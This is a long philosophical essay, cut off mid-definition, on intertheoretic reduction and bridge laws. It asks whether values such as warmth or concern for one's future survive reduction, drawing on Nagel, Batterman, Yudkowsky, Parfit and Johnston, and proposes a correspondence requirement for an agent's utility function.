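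Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defended the resulting "generalized Nagel–Schaffner model", which has three steps. They argued that its supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that do not refute it.

| Step | For a gas |
|---|---|
| From the reducing theory and assumptions about the case, derive a law in the reducing theory's own terms | pV ≈ ⅔N⟨E⟩ |
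| Use bridge laws to replace those terms with the old theory's | pV ≈ NkT |
| Show that the result is strongly analogous to the old law | pV = NkT |

Rosaler writes "≈" in the first two rows because the assumptions about molecules are only approximately true. In the model, the assumptions in the first step must not entail the old law by themselves and must use only the reducing theory's own concepts, because otherwise reduction would be too easy. The model also allows partial reductions, which recover only some of the old laws.

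Rosaler objects that the phrase "strongly analogous" does not settle which quantities have to agree, how closely, or under what conditions. His own account requires a function that maps states of the new model to states of the old one. A later version, quoted in Lorenzetti's *The Justification Gap Problem for Theory Reduction* (2024), requires the new model's solution, once translated by this function, to match the old model's solution at least as closely as the old model matches the real system. An old model that was accurate to one per cent need only be recovered to within one per cent. This sets the tolerance in a principled way and does not require the new model to reproduce the old model's errors.

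Other philosophers, known as New Wave reductionists, hold that the analogy can be stronger or weaker, and that its strength determines what happens to the old theory's objects. If the analogy is strong, the objects survive under a new description, as light waves did when physicists identified them with electromagnetic waves. If it is weak, scientists drop them, as chemists dropped phlogiston. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* reports the criticism that the cases with a strong analogy are just Nagel's reductions in new terminology, while those with a weak one are replacements, not reductions.

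### Many realizations, and reductions that are too easy

Bridge laws face another difficulty when very different things can have the same property, which is called multiple realization. The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature, though it contains no molecules, so the bridge law for temperature seems to become a list: mean kinetic energy in a gas, something else in radiation, and so on. Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, notes that Nagel had already excluded unmanageable lists. Nagel suggested that the reducing theory's side of a bridge law should play a role in that theory, so it cannot be a million pages long or a jumble of unrelated alternatives.

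Another option is a separate bridge law for each kind of system. In *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011) argue that such local reductions do not reduce the theory and cannot retain its scientific quality, and propose a way to combine them with Nagel's approach. Temperature is less of a problem than it looks because statistical mechanics has a general definition that covers both gases and radiation, based on how the number of microscopic arrangements open to a system grows with its energy. A term like "coin" is harder to reduce because coins need not have any physical property in common that other objects lack.

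*Scientific Reduction* also describes a formal worry. If reduction is only derivation, every theory reduces to itself and to any inconsistent theory, because a contradiction entails everything. But Nagel added non-formal conditions: the premises should be well established, and the reducing theory should be better established than the reduced one and should unify, correct and extend what scientists knew. These conditions rule out both cases, since no theory is better established than itself and an inconsistent theory is not established at all. Van Riel (2011), in *Nagelian Reduction beyond the Nagel Model*, argues that Nagel's official formula conflicts with his own careful remarks about reduction. The worry therefore counts against the formula, but answering it with non-formal conditions means that logic alone cannot show that a reduction has succeeded.

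### Reduction by taking a limit

In 1973 Thomas Nickles pointed out that physicists and philosophers use "reduce" in opposite directions. Philosophers say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity, meaning that one can derive the old theory from the new. Physicists say that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics, meaning that the new theory becomes the old one as some quantity ε goes to zero. Rosaler complains that the physicists' formula, "the limit of the new theory is the old theory", is too schematic as it stands and does not explain why such a limit should account for the old theory's success.

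The formula works best when the limit is regular, meaning that the new theory's solutions approach the old theory's smoothly. For example, relativistic kinetic energy is Newton's ½mv² multiplied by a series whose correction terms shrink steadily as the speed falls. Fritz Rohrlich proposed that such a series makes the derivation of the old mathematics rigorous. On his proposal, Schaffner's "corrected theory" is Newton's formula plus the small terms, and it is strongly analogous to the original formula because those terms are small.

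In a singular limit, the behaviour at ε = 0 differs in kind from the behaviour at every small nonzero value of ε. *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, by the philosopher Robert Batterman, illustrates this with two quadratic equations.

| ε | Solutions of x² + x − 9ε = 0 (regular) | Solutions of εx² + x − 9 = 0 (singular) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 and −1.083 | 8.31 and −108.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.0089 and −1.0089 | 8.92 and −1,008.9 |
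| 0 | 0 and −1 | 9 only |

In the right-hand column, one solution runs off toward minus infinity as ε shrinks and is missing altogether when ε is zero.

The wave theory of light is related to the older ray theory by a singular limit. Where two equal beams cross, their waves produce bright and dark stripes. Halving the wavelength makes the stripes half as wide, but the dark ones stay just as dark. The ray theory, which should correspond to a wavelength of zero, predicts even brightness. At a typical point, the brightness keeps rising and falling as the wavelength shrinks and never settles at the ray theory's value.

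The physicist Michael Berry drew attention to such cases, and Batterman argues that they are typical. He includes quantum and classical mechanics among them. He holds that neither sense of reduction seems possible when the limit is singular, though he presents this as his own opinion and not the standard view. Drago goes further and treats a singular limit as a mathematical definition of incommensurability, Kuhn's and Feyerabend's term for the relation between theories whose basic concepts do not match.

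Butterfield replies with the example of boiling water. Physicists usually define boiling and similar changes by a singularity, a point where some thermodynamic quantity jumps or becomes infinite. In statistical mechanics, under very general conditions, a singularity requires infinitely many molecules, and a litre of water has only about 3 × 10²⁵. But physicists can deduce both the exact singularity in the infinite limit and a weaker but still striking version of the same behaviour for a finite number of molecules. Only the weaker version is physically real, and the infinite limit is an idealization. The crossed beams allow a similar answer. When the stripes are too fine for an eye or a camera to separate, the eye or camera registers their average brightness, which does equal the ray theory's value.

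The reply is convincing about these cases, but it relies on a broad reading of Nagel. Butterfield accepts any deduction that meets the ordinary standards of mathematics and physics, including one that takes limits, and he grants that this narrows his disagreement with Batterman. Batterman's examples still show that setting a quantity to zero may not be enough to recover the old theory, since for the beams one also has to specify how finely someone is looking.

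### What kind of statement is a bridge law?

Nagel considered whether a bridge law follows from the meanings of its terms, is a convention, or states a fact. The first option is implausible for temperature, since people used thermometers competently without knowing anything about molecules. Schaffner made the same point about heredity, since scientists needed difficult experiments, not an analysis of the word "gene", to establish that genes are DNA.

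The bridge law between temperature and mean kinetic energy depends on the fact that helium and argon in contact reach equal mean kinetic energies, whatever units we use. The size of a kelvin, however, is a matter of convention, like the unit of a utility function. Since 2019 the International System of Units has set it by fixing the value of the Boltzmann constant, k.

Philosophers who regard bridge laws as factual disagree about whether these laws must state identities or only correlations. Lawrence Sklar held that light waves are electromagnetic waves, not merely correlated with them. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues argue that it is enough for a derivation if the old term applies wherever the new one does. Jaegwon Kim objected that a mere correlation needs explaining. If a bridge law only correlates pain with a brain state, one can still ask why that state goes with pain and not with an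 itch. Measurements alone cannot settle the dispute, because an identity and a perfect correlation predict the same readings.

Philosophers also disagree about what would confirm a bridge law. Tešić cites James Joule's experiments on heat in support of the law for temperature, and experiments by Heinrich Hertz and Otto Wiener in support of identifying light with electromagnetic waves. But according to Lorenzetti, Nagel granted that bridge laws cannot be tested independently, and Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues agree. In their view, physicists start with both theories and look for a link that makes the derivation work, so they obtain the bridge law from the gas law rather than the reverse. This seems too pessimistic for gases. The spread of molecular speeds broadens the lines in a gas's spectrum, so physicists can estimate the mean kinetic energy from the width of the lines and compare it with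 a thermometer reading, without measuring pressure. This test relies on a theory of light, but most tests in physics rely on some further theory.

It is unclear which theory a bridge law belongs to. Mechanics has no temperature and thermodynamics has no molecules, so neither can supply the link alone. *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) argues that earlier accounts were wrong to try to fit such links inside one of the two theories, and that the links need a separate "bridge theory". De Blanc's agent has the same problem, because neither its classical model nor its quantum model contains a statement of which quantum quantity is temperature.

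### What justifies one bridge law over another

Lorenzetti calls this the justification gap. If the only reason to accept a bridge law is that it yields the desired result, the bridge law is ad hoc and reduction becomes trivial. Accounts that replace bridge laws with mathematical maps between models have the same gap, because they do not explain why only some maps count as reductions. C. Ulises Moulines warned in 1984 that two theories about completely different things might happen to have matching structures. For example, a weight bobbing on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit obey equations of the same form, but that does not make one reducible to the other.

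Lorenzetti's solution is functionalism, the view that to be a certain thing is to play a certain role. One defines the old quantity by its role in the old theory, then looks for a quantity in the new theory that plays the same role. If mean kinetic energy plays the role of temperature, the bridge law linking them is justified. Lorenzetti does not claim that this is the only solution, and accepts that it works only where the role captures the quantity. *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) takes a similar approach to mass, and notes that old and new concepts routinely match only imperfectly.

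Eleanor Knox and David Wallace argued in 2023 that reduction by mathematical maps does not need functionalism. They said that to be a liquid of a certain viscosity is to satisfy certain equations of flow. Once physicists have derived that large numbers of molecules satisfy those equations, no further theory of reduction is needed. Lorenzetti answers that this claim about what it is to be a liquid is itself functionalism, and that the derivation counts as a reduction because of it. That seems correct, and it means the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

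It is harder to decide how much to include in the role. For simplicity, Lorenzetti defines the role of temperature by the gas law alone, but in a single gas this does not pick out kinetic energy. In helium, for example, the mean squared speed fits the law equally well, because it differs from the mean kinetic energy only by a constant factor. When helium is in contact with argon, only their mean kinetic energies become equal, which distinguishes the two quantities. The role also has to include how people observe the quantity, or the spring and the circuit would pass the test. De Blanc's procedure for translating goals, which matches the states of two models by how they behave, is open to the same doubt.

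### How evidence crosses a reduction

Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann regard consistency and shared evidence as the main benefits of a reduction. *Confirmation and Reduction* (2010) uses probabilities to show how a reduction lets two theories share evidence. In their analysis, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability. Before the reduction, evidence that bears only on the kinetic theory leaves the probability of the gas law unchanged. After the reduction, the kinetic theory supports the equation for molecules, this equation yields its translation into temperature, and the translation supports the original gas law. If each of these links is positive, evidence for either theory confirms the other.

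Tešić accepts this conclusion but finds a fault in the middle of the chain. The original analysis gave the translated law a probability of 1 if the molecular law is true and 0 if it is false. Each law therefore entails the other, although reduction should run in one direction. These values also exclude partial reductions and force the two laws to have the same probability. Most of these problems come from the 0. Replacing it with a probability a between 0 and 1 removes the mutual entailment, but the translated law is then always more probable than the molecular one. Tešić therefore also gave a probability, b, to the bridge law, which the original analysis had taken for granted. The translated law is now certain if the molecular law and the bridge law are both true, and otherwise has probability a, which Tešić expects to be low.

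Evidence still crosses in both directions under the same conditions, and it adds to whatever support a theory already had. But the amount that crosses now depends on b. Rearranged, Tešić's formula for evidence about the new theory is

rise in the old theory's probability = rise in the new theory's probability × d₁ × b(1 − a) × d₂.

Here d₁ is how much more probable the molecular law is if the new theory is true than if it is false, and d₂ is how much more probable the old law is if its translated version is true than if it is false. Suppose an experiment raises the new theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, d₁ and d₂ are both 0.8, and a is 0.1. The old theory's probability then rises by about 0.21 if b is 0.9, by 0.12 if b is 0.5, and by only 0.02 if b is 0.1.

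Feyerabend's objection limits how one can read this result. Evidence for Newton's theory cannot make it more probable that Galileo's law is exactly true, because the two are incompatible. In such cases d₂ is positive only if "the old theory" means the claim that the old laws are approximately right in the old domain. The formula then describes how confidence in the new theory can support continued reliance on the old one, to the extent that one trusts the bridge law. The formula covers only probabilities, and a bridge law may not carry an agent's utilities from one theory to the other in the same way.

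## Whether a thing keeps its value when it is reduced to something else

Suppose an agent values warmth for its own sake, and physicists then establish that warmth is the disordered motion of molecules. It seems natural to conclude that the agent should now value that motion. The inference has three steps:

1. The agent values X.
2. X turns out to be Y.
3. So the agent should value Y.

A bridge law, such as the one between temperature and mean kinetic energy, can supply step 2. But step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because people can want a thing under one description and not under another. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but not his mother, although Jocasta was his mother.

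Oedipus did not know who Jocasta was, whereas an agent that accepts a bridge law knows that X is Y. This knowledge does constrain the agent's values. A utility function gives each outcome one number, so an agent that takes "a warm room" and "a room full of fast molecules" to be the same outcome must value them equally. If it used to give the warm room 10 and the fast molecules 0, it can now give both 10, both 0, or both 4. When Oedipus learned the truth, he became horrified at having married Jocasta, rather than glad to have married his mother.

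If the bridge law states only a correlation, even this constraint no longer applies. A concertgoer may value the music but not the applause that always follows it. In either case, the inference needs another premise, about value rather than physics, to determine which of the old numbers to keep.

### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky proposed such a premise in the Arbital entry *Rescuing the utility function*. He started from "saving the phenomena", the rule that new theories must reproduce familiar observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre, for example, explained why it still appears to rise and set each day. A new theory may make surprising predictions about places where nobody has looked, but by default people should expect familiar observations, such as the colour of the sky, to stay the same.

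Under Yudkowsky's rule for values, discovering what things consist of should not, by default, change what people value. Someone who cares about moral responsibility or subjective experience should keep caring about them after learning that people consist of parts. He noted that the word "should" makes this a norm. He was not predicting how people will react, and he allowed that other considerations may override the default.

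His main example is an imaginary version of humanity that values warmth in the world itself. These people are not satisfied with feeling warm, just as someone who wants friends to be happy is not satisfied with falsely believing that they are. When scientists suggest that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the people picture small objects rushing about, feel no warmth at the thought, and reject the idea, but the scientists later prove it.

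Physics has no basic ingredient called heat, but warm water still contains heat, because the parts of heat turned out to be moving particles. Yudkowsky recommended reacting to this discovery by accepting that valuable things can have parts, so nobody has to settle for a substitute. Another possible reaction is despair, because the universe seems to contain only particles without temperature, and the heat a finger feels in hot water seems to be an illusion.

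Yudkowsky also explained why people feel little when they think of moving particles. People are born with a picture of the world in which warmth is a basic quality, and their emotions attach to that picture automatically. Their emotions do not attach automatically to models they learn later, which fits Dai's observation that people keep their preferences tied to an everyday model of the world. An agent that could rewrite its own emotions could attach them to the new model. People cannot do this, so Yudkowsky suggested that they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast-moving particles.

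He argued that someone who despairs that "There is really no such thing as heat!" is making a claim about value, though it looks like a statement of fact. Both sides agree that physics has no basic ingredient called heat, but the despairing person adds that only a basic ingredient would be worth caring about. This is a good diagnosis of the despair, but it does not refute it, because the claim that moving particles deserve the feelings people had about warmth is also a claim about value.

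Some reductions are easy to accept because people can see how the parts make up the whole. People don't value a sock less when they learn that it is made of woven threads. Heat is harder, though one can picture fast molecules breaking the bonds that hold an ice cube together. If the link between heat and motion were too complicated to picture, it would look like an arbitrary bridge law, and relying on it would feel like self-deception. Yudkowsky thought that the same arguments should apply even then. The agent would also have to account for its uncertainty about the bridge law. If it assigns warmth a utility of 10 and the absence of warmth 0, and is 60 per cent sure that molecular motion is warmth, the motion has an expected utility of 6.

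### Three agents

To say why anyone should adopt the rule, Yudkowsky compared three agents.

| Agent | Attitude to warmth | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | Has feelings about warmth, but has not decided what they apply to | No, and it wants to resolve the tension |
| Indifferent | Has erased these feelings and does not want them back | Yes |
| Rescuing | Feels about disordered kinetic energy as people feel about warmth | Yes |

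Arbital's entry acknowledges that a desire for consistency does not determine which of the other agents the confused agent should become. Arguments would not persuade the indifferent agent to value heat, much as they would not persuade people to value paperclips, and they would not persuade the rescuing agent to stop valuing heat.

Yudkowsky therefore appealed to the confused agent's existing intuitions. He argued that it does not seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. An agent with such a function would be indifferent between all its options and could not choose among them.

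This appeal is a good reason to avoid a general policy of dropping everything that turns out to have parts, but it does not show that any particular value should survive. An agent that gives up only warmth keeps its other values and can still plan. Its utility function becomes zero everywhere only if it treats all its other values the same way.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a loop in his reasoning. Many people feel that rightness is a basic feature of the world. If there is no such feature, the "should" in "people should rescue their values" needs rescuing too. He wrote that one could equally call this circular or self-consistent. But the indifferent agent is also self-consistent, so this defence gives no reason to prefer rescue to indifference.

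He thought it was perhaps lucky that human beings cannot rewrite their own minds. Someone persuaded by an argument to admire indifference to warmth still has the old feelings, and may later "snap out of it". An agent that deleted its feelings because of the argument would have nothing left to bring it back.

Yudkowsky also offered a test for whether a rescue has gone well. The result should look like something you would have taken for granted if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested you should be upset about it. Someone raised this way would probably have valued heat as disordered kinetic energy without much thought. He applied the same test to moral responsibility, which many people find hard to reconcile with deterministic laws of physics.

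The test holds a person's feelings fixed and changes only their beliefs. That makes sense for people, who would have felt the warmth of a fire whatever they had been taught about it. It is less helpful for de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent, which has no feelings behind its utility function. If the agent had known quantum mechanics from the start, its designers would have had to write a different function, and the test does not determine which one.

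### Old values with no single counterpart

Molecular motion matches warmth closely, which makes warmth an easy case. In Yudkowsky's harder case, people value the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, then discover that the two are physically different. By default both would inherit the old value, so there would be two physical kinds of valuable warmth. But the discovery might change how people feel about chili. Yudkowsky granted that it is then less obvious which physical things should inherit the value.

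A third candidate comes from biology. Capsaicin, the compound that makes chili peppers hot, activates a receptor in nerve cells that also responds to scalding temperatures. Someone could decide that they had valued the activity of this receptor all along. This would reunite the two kinds of heat, but it would turn a value about the world into a value about sensations, and Yudkowsky's imaginary people wanted the world itself to be warm. To choose among the candidates, they have to work out what they cared about in warmth, and they cannot learn that from chemistry.

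People sometimes build a moral theory on a mistaken physical one. Suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and concluded that the fluid was what made warmth good. If physicists then showed that there is no such fluid, Yudkowsky would return to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attach that feeling to molecular motion, rather than look for the thing most like caloric, perhaps electricity.

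Yudkowsky treated loss of faith in the same way. Someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stops believing in God, could despair, look for the nearest thing to a god, or return to the moral feelings that came before the theory. All three responses are consistent, but he expected a confused person to find the last one most appealing.

People cannot go back in this way if the mistaken picture is innate. Yudkowsky imagined aliens born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. If they begin to doubt this, they might obey any queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. Either response would preserve part of the old value, and the aliens would have to choose between them.

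Some moral theories don't rest on a factual mistake. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice believes in private property and then realizes that property consists of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. She could keep her whole theory and accept that people can own atoms.

Arbital's entry leaves open how many such theories a rescue should preserve, and gives arguments on both sides. Most explicit moral theories may be incoherent or evil, which is a reason to go back to the feelings. But people are not born believing that all thinking beings should have rights. They may have come to believe it partly through factual claims that Yudkowsky regards as mistaken, such as that God created all souls equal. Rejecting every theory that depended on a mistake could therefore discard some of the values people now consider most important.

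### Parfit on concern for one's own future

Philosophers have argued at greater length about special concern for one's own future, a value that nearly everyone holds. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked what happens to this concern if a person is no more than a body and the history of a mind.

Parfit imagines a machine called the Teletransporter. It records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact copy. The person who wakes up on Mars seems to remember the traveller's whole life. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars, and others think the traveller has died and been replaced by a replica.

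Parfit defended reductionism about persons, the view that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. Non-reductionists believe in a further fact, such as the presence of an immaterial soul. In Parfit's account, the links between the stages of a person's life are mainly psychological. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links, so it can reach back to childhood even if few direct memories do. Parfit called the two together relation R.

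In the inference at the start of this section, X is now being the same person and Y is relation R. Parfit considered two views about whether concern for X should pass to Y:

- The Extreme Claim is that if reductionism is true, people have no reason to be specially concerned about their own futures.
- The Moderate Claim is that relation R gives them such a reason.

Richard Swinburne, a non-reductionist, held that without the further fact people ought to be indifferent to whether they live or die, because continuity has no value in itself. John Perry, a reductionist, came close to the Extreme Claim. Everyone has some reason to prevent a stranger's pain, but Perry could find nothing in his account of identity to justify an additional reason to prevent one's own future pain, unless that pain would interfere with one's present projects.

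Parfit examined several replies, including two of his own, and rejected them all. He had argued that psychological continuity must matter, because nobody could act or plan without memory and intention. But Swinburne could agree that continuity matters when combined with the further fact, and still deny that it matters alone. Parfit had also compared the further fact to the sun and continuity to the moon in daytime, and suggested that the moon may dominate the sky once people stop believing in the sun. Swinburne could answer that this would still be night rather than day.

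Another reply appeals to love. Parents have reason to care specially about their children, and no further fact of identity connects a parent with a child. If love can give such reasons, perhaps relation R can too. Parfit thought this reply also fails. A defender of the Extreme Claim can ask why parents should care now about what will happen to their children later, so the comparison assumes what it was meant to show.

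Parfit found no argument that refutes either claim, and concluded that both are defensible. His conclusion closely resembles Yudkowsky's about the two consistent agents. Someone who accepts the Extreme Claim is like the agent that stops valuing warmth, and someone who accepts the Moderate Claim is like the agent that values kinetic energy.

Parfit reported that he became less concerned about his own future when he gave up non-reductionism, although he still cared about it much more than about a stranger's. He expected other people's concern to survive too, because evolution favours animals that care about their own futures. He thought this explanation neither supports nor undermines the concern. But people cannot justify the concern by pointing out that everyone has it, since everyone would have it even if it were unjustified. Similarly, Yudkowsky's appeal to feelings that come before any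 theory may persuade someone who has those feelings, but having them is not evidence that they are correct.

The evolutionary explanation also suggests that concern for one's future is older than any belief in souls. If so, the soul may be like caloric, a theory people added later to explain a feeling they already had. Yudkowsky's method of returning to the feeling would then favour the Moderate Claim.

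Accepting the Moderate Claim can still change how people live, even in ordinary cases, because their concern for the future now rests on relation R. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, psychological connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over the years. Parfit argued that people can therefore rationally care less about their distant futures. At thirty, someone might have only a few direct psychological links with the person they will be at seventy, and so might reasonably save less for retirement than before.

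### The argument from below

In a later essay, Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), argued that identity itself cannot be what gives people reason to care about their futures. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's identity over time is nothing more than a set of other facts.
2. Where one fact is nothing more than others, any rational or moral importance belongs to those others.
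3. So personal identity cannot be important in itself.

The philosopher Mark Johnston named this the Argument from Below. It runs in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky's rule, which starts with the value of warmth and transfers it to the moving particles. Parfit started with the lower-level facts and argued that if they do not matter in themselves, the higher-level fact does not matter either.

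Parfit applied the argument to an imaginary operation. He imagined that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and that surgeons can replace them with healthy copies. They could do this in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting the copies. Or they could remove the whole brain and then insert all the copies. He ends up with the same new cells either way.

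On one common view, a person survives only if enough of the brain continues to exist. A brain can survive gradual replacement but not complete removal, so the patient would live through the hundred operations and die in the single one. Parfit asked whether it could matter so much that the surgeons removed all the old cells before inserting any new ones. He concluded that if this order does not matter, and the patient's death consists in nothing more, then a death of this kind does not matter.

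Johnston answered with an Argument from Above, in which a lower-level fact that is unimportant in itself can gain importance by making up an important higher-level fact. Parfit compared the two arguments in several cases.

| Higher-level fact | Lower-level fact | Argument from below | Argument from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irreversibly unconscious patient is alive | The heart and other organs still work | The organs' working has no value in itself, so being alive in this state has none | Being alive is good, so it is good that the heart keeps beating |
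| A choice was free | It had one kind of cause and not another | The difference between the causes is trivial, so freedom cannot decide who deserves punishment | Freedom matters, so the kind of cause matters |
| A patient survives brain surgery | The surgeons alternated between removing and inserting cells | The order is trivial, so survival in this sense is unimportant | Survival matters, so the order matters |

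Parfit found the argument from below more plausible in every row, though for free choice he only assumed for the sake of argument that the causes are trivial. His verdict on the surgery is convincing because the patient still wakes up with the same memories, plans and character after either operation.

To separate identity from relation R completely, Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two bodies exactly like his own. He supposed that each half could support a full mental life. If only one half survived, the person who woke up would be Parfit. If both survived, two people would wake up. They could not both be Parfit, and neither would have a better claim to be him. Yet his relation to each would be the same as if the other half had not survived. Parfit concluded that he would lose nothing important by dividing.

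He compared this with a community in which children always come in pairs and an only child suffers psychological harm. People there believe every child needs a twin. When some mothers have triplets, those children technically have no twin, but they come to no harm because each child just needs at least one sibling.

### Johnston's objection

Johnston set out his main objection in the essay *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves*. *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism* (Hidalgo, 2024) describes the objection as combining the second step of the argument from below with materialism, the view that all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. Particles have no rational or moral importance in themselves, so if only the lower-level facts can matter, nothing matters. Johnston took this conclusion to be absurd and rejected the principle that led to it.

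Johnston proposed instead that the value of a thing need not be the sum of the values of what makes it up. Hidalgo gives the example of a painting, which may be valuable in its own right although the paint and canvas are valuable only because they compose it. Similarly, a person's survival could matter in itself even if the facts about cells and memories matter only because survival consists in them.

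Parfit replied before Johnston's essay appeared in print. He agreed that the lowest-level facts are not always the ones that matter, and restricted his principle to cases where the higher-level fact is merely conceptual. Suppose you know several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learn that this makes them a copse. You have learned how English speakers use a word, but nothing more about the hill. Parfit thought personal identity is like this. Someone who knows everything about a future person's body and psychological links to the present, and who understands the word "person", has nothing left to find out about what will happen.

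According to Parfit, particles are different because someone who knew how the particles in a person's body moved, and who understood ordinary concepts, still could not work out everything about that person. In a later paper, he added that they would also need sciences such as chemistry, biology and psychology. His restricted principle therefore does not imply that paintings and people are worthless.

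He called his position "realism about importance" and summed it up as "What matters is reality, not how it is described." He illustrated it with the sickness he always felt when crossing the English Channel. He knew exactly how he would feel on the next crossing, but could still wonder whether to call the feeling pain. He cared that he would feel sick, but not whether the word "pain" applied. But if he asked a doctor whether a treatment would be painful, he would be asking about something he did not yet know.

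The link between temperature and molecular motion is an empirical discovery, not a conceptual truth, so the restricted principle does not apply to it. The principle therefore gives no reason to stop valuing warmth or to start valuing molecular motion.

The principle does apply to some of the choices facing Dai's coin-collecting robot. Suppose the robot has learned everything about a metal disc, including what it is made of, who made it, and which shops accept it. Whether the disc is "really" a coin may then be only a question about how to use the word "coin". If Parfit is right, the robot should not base its decision on the word, and has to choose which of the underlying facts to care about.

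Johnston objected to the reply in a 2010 book, arguing that reductionism about persons is not a conceptual truth, because nobody could establish it just by reflecting on concepts. Hidalgo agrees, and points out that Parfit himself rejected souls partly for lack of evidence and thought strong evidence of reincarnation would have supported their existence. Hidalgo concludes that Parfit never adequately answered Johnston.

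That verdict seems too harsh. Parfit claimed only that a person who knew the relevant facts, and had no false beliefs about what persons are, could work out the rest. We may need evidence to establish that there are no souls, just as we need evidence that there is nothing on the hill except trees. Once we know there are no souls, the remaining step could still be conceptual.

But this defence may revive Johnston's objection. Suppose someone can do any calculation and knows the position and motion of every particle in a kitchen, and that the kitchen contains nothing else. If they understand the word "boiling", they could perhaps work out that the kettle is boiling without first studying chemistry. The step from particles to kettles would then be conceptual too, and the restricted principle would again threaten the value of everything made of particles. People need chemistry because they cannot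 do the calculation, and it would be odd if a thing's importance depended on how well someone can calculate.

Hidalgo's own solution is a more radical reductionism that some Buddhist philosophers developed. Parfit quotes Buddhist texts according to which there are no persons, only mental and material elements to which people give conventional names, but he thought this view went too far. He thought people were right to conclude that there had never been any witches, only persecuted women, but that they should still accept that nations and persons exist, even though neither exists separately from its parts.

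### Running the argument in reverse

Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, identifies a more general weakness in arguments from below. These arguments start from the observation that some lower-level fact does not seem to matter when considered apart from the higher-level fact. An opponent can accept this and still hold that the lower-level fact matters because of the higher-level fact it makes up. The argument needs some further reason to rule that out.

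Kowalczyk gives an example in which the reverse argument seems right. Suppose scientists discovered that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres called C-fibres. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker, because each has a fatty sheath. Whether a nerve fibre has a sheath does not seem important in itself. But if only fibres without a sheath produced pain, people would conclude that the sheath matters a great deal, not that pain is unimportant.

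Parfit could accept this example, since the link between pain and nerve fibres is not conceptual. He thought that whether an injured insect is in great pain or feels nothing is a real question, not a choice between two descriptions. The example does not refute his restricted principle, but it does show that an agent cannot test its values by looking at each lower-level fact separately and discarding those that seem unimportant.

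Yudkowsky's account of emotion gives a further reason for caution. In practice, considering a fact "in itself" means considering it under a lower-level description, and people's feelings often fail to respond to unfamiliar descriptions. A list of the positions of the roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms in a happy friend's body would not move any reader, even if those positions determined whether the friend was happy. This problem affects Parfit's own cases less because he described them in familiar terms, such as a beating heart or the order of steps in an operation.

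### Where value attaches

Each side has to assume something about what has value, and that assumption doesn't follow from any bridge law. Parfit assumed that only what happens can matter, and that a higher-level fact adds no importance if it merely redescribes what happens. Johnston assumed that persons can matter in their own right, and that their importance then extends to whatever makes them up. Yudkowsky assumed that people valued warmth as they knew it in ordinary life, rather than a theory of what warmth is. Someone who had wanted only a basic, irreducible heat would be right to conclude from physics that it doesn't exist.

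Johnston defended his assumption in *Reasons and reductionism* (1992). The boundaries people draw in ordinary life, such as those between one person and another, may not match any fundamental division in nature. Johnston argued that if the concerns behind these boundaries withstand criticism, the boundaries are "as 'deep' as anything ever gets". His defense therefore depends on what counts as withstanding criticism. Philosophers often explain this by reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments.

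Johnston later moved closer to Parfit on one point. Kowalczyk describes several papers in which Johnston discusses "personites", beings that are like persons but do not last as long. If a person is a series of stages, then the stages of your life up to your fortieth birthday also form a series, which differs only in ending sooner. Johnston argued that such a series would have the same moral status as a person.

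The consequences would be strange, as in Johnston's example of Mark, who spends a month on a difficult Hungarian course so that he can enjoy a summer in Budapest. Many of his personites do the studying and cease to exist before the trip. It would be wrong to force other people to work for a month for the sake of Mark's holiday, so it would seem wrong for Mark to study. Johnston rejected this conclusion and blamed the view of persons that led to it.

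One could try to save that view by saying that persons matter more simply because they are persons. Johnston replied that, on a reductionist view, only the way people use the word "person" could distinguish persons from certain very similar series, and that a difference in wording cannot matter. Parfit had used a similar premise against him. Kowalczyk denies that reductionism makes the difference one of wording, arguing that the facts about bodies and memories are compatible with there being no persons at all. Since words cannot bring new things into existence, the bridge laws from those facts to persons must be more than rules of language. That conclusion is plausible only if persons are unlike copses, because nobody needs a special law to get from a group of trees to a copse.

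Kowalczyk also raises a question that both reductionists and their opponents have to answer. Even if every person were an immaterial soul, one could still ask why it matters whether a later benefit goes to the same soul that bore an earlier burden. The existence of Swinburne's further fact would not explain why it was worth caring about. Similarly, if physicists had found that heat was a basic ingredient of the universe, this would not have explained why anyone should want the world to be warm.

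## A correspondence requirement for utility functions

An agent that decides to keep its old values, at least under the conditions where its old world model worked, still needs a way to check whether a particular new utility function preserves them. Post's principle suggests restricting the new function to the old domain, translating it, and comparing the result with the old function.

### The definition

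Let u₀ be the old utility function and u₁ the new one. Let the old domain, D, be the set of outcomes in the new world model that meet the conditions under which the old model worked well. Let φ be a bridge map that translates each outcome in D into an outcome of the old model. For de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent, an outcome in D might be a quantum state of the air in an ordinary room, which φ would translate as "the room is at 20 degrees".

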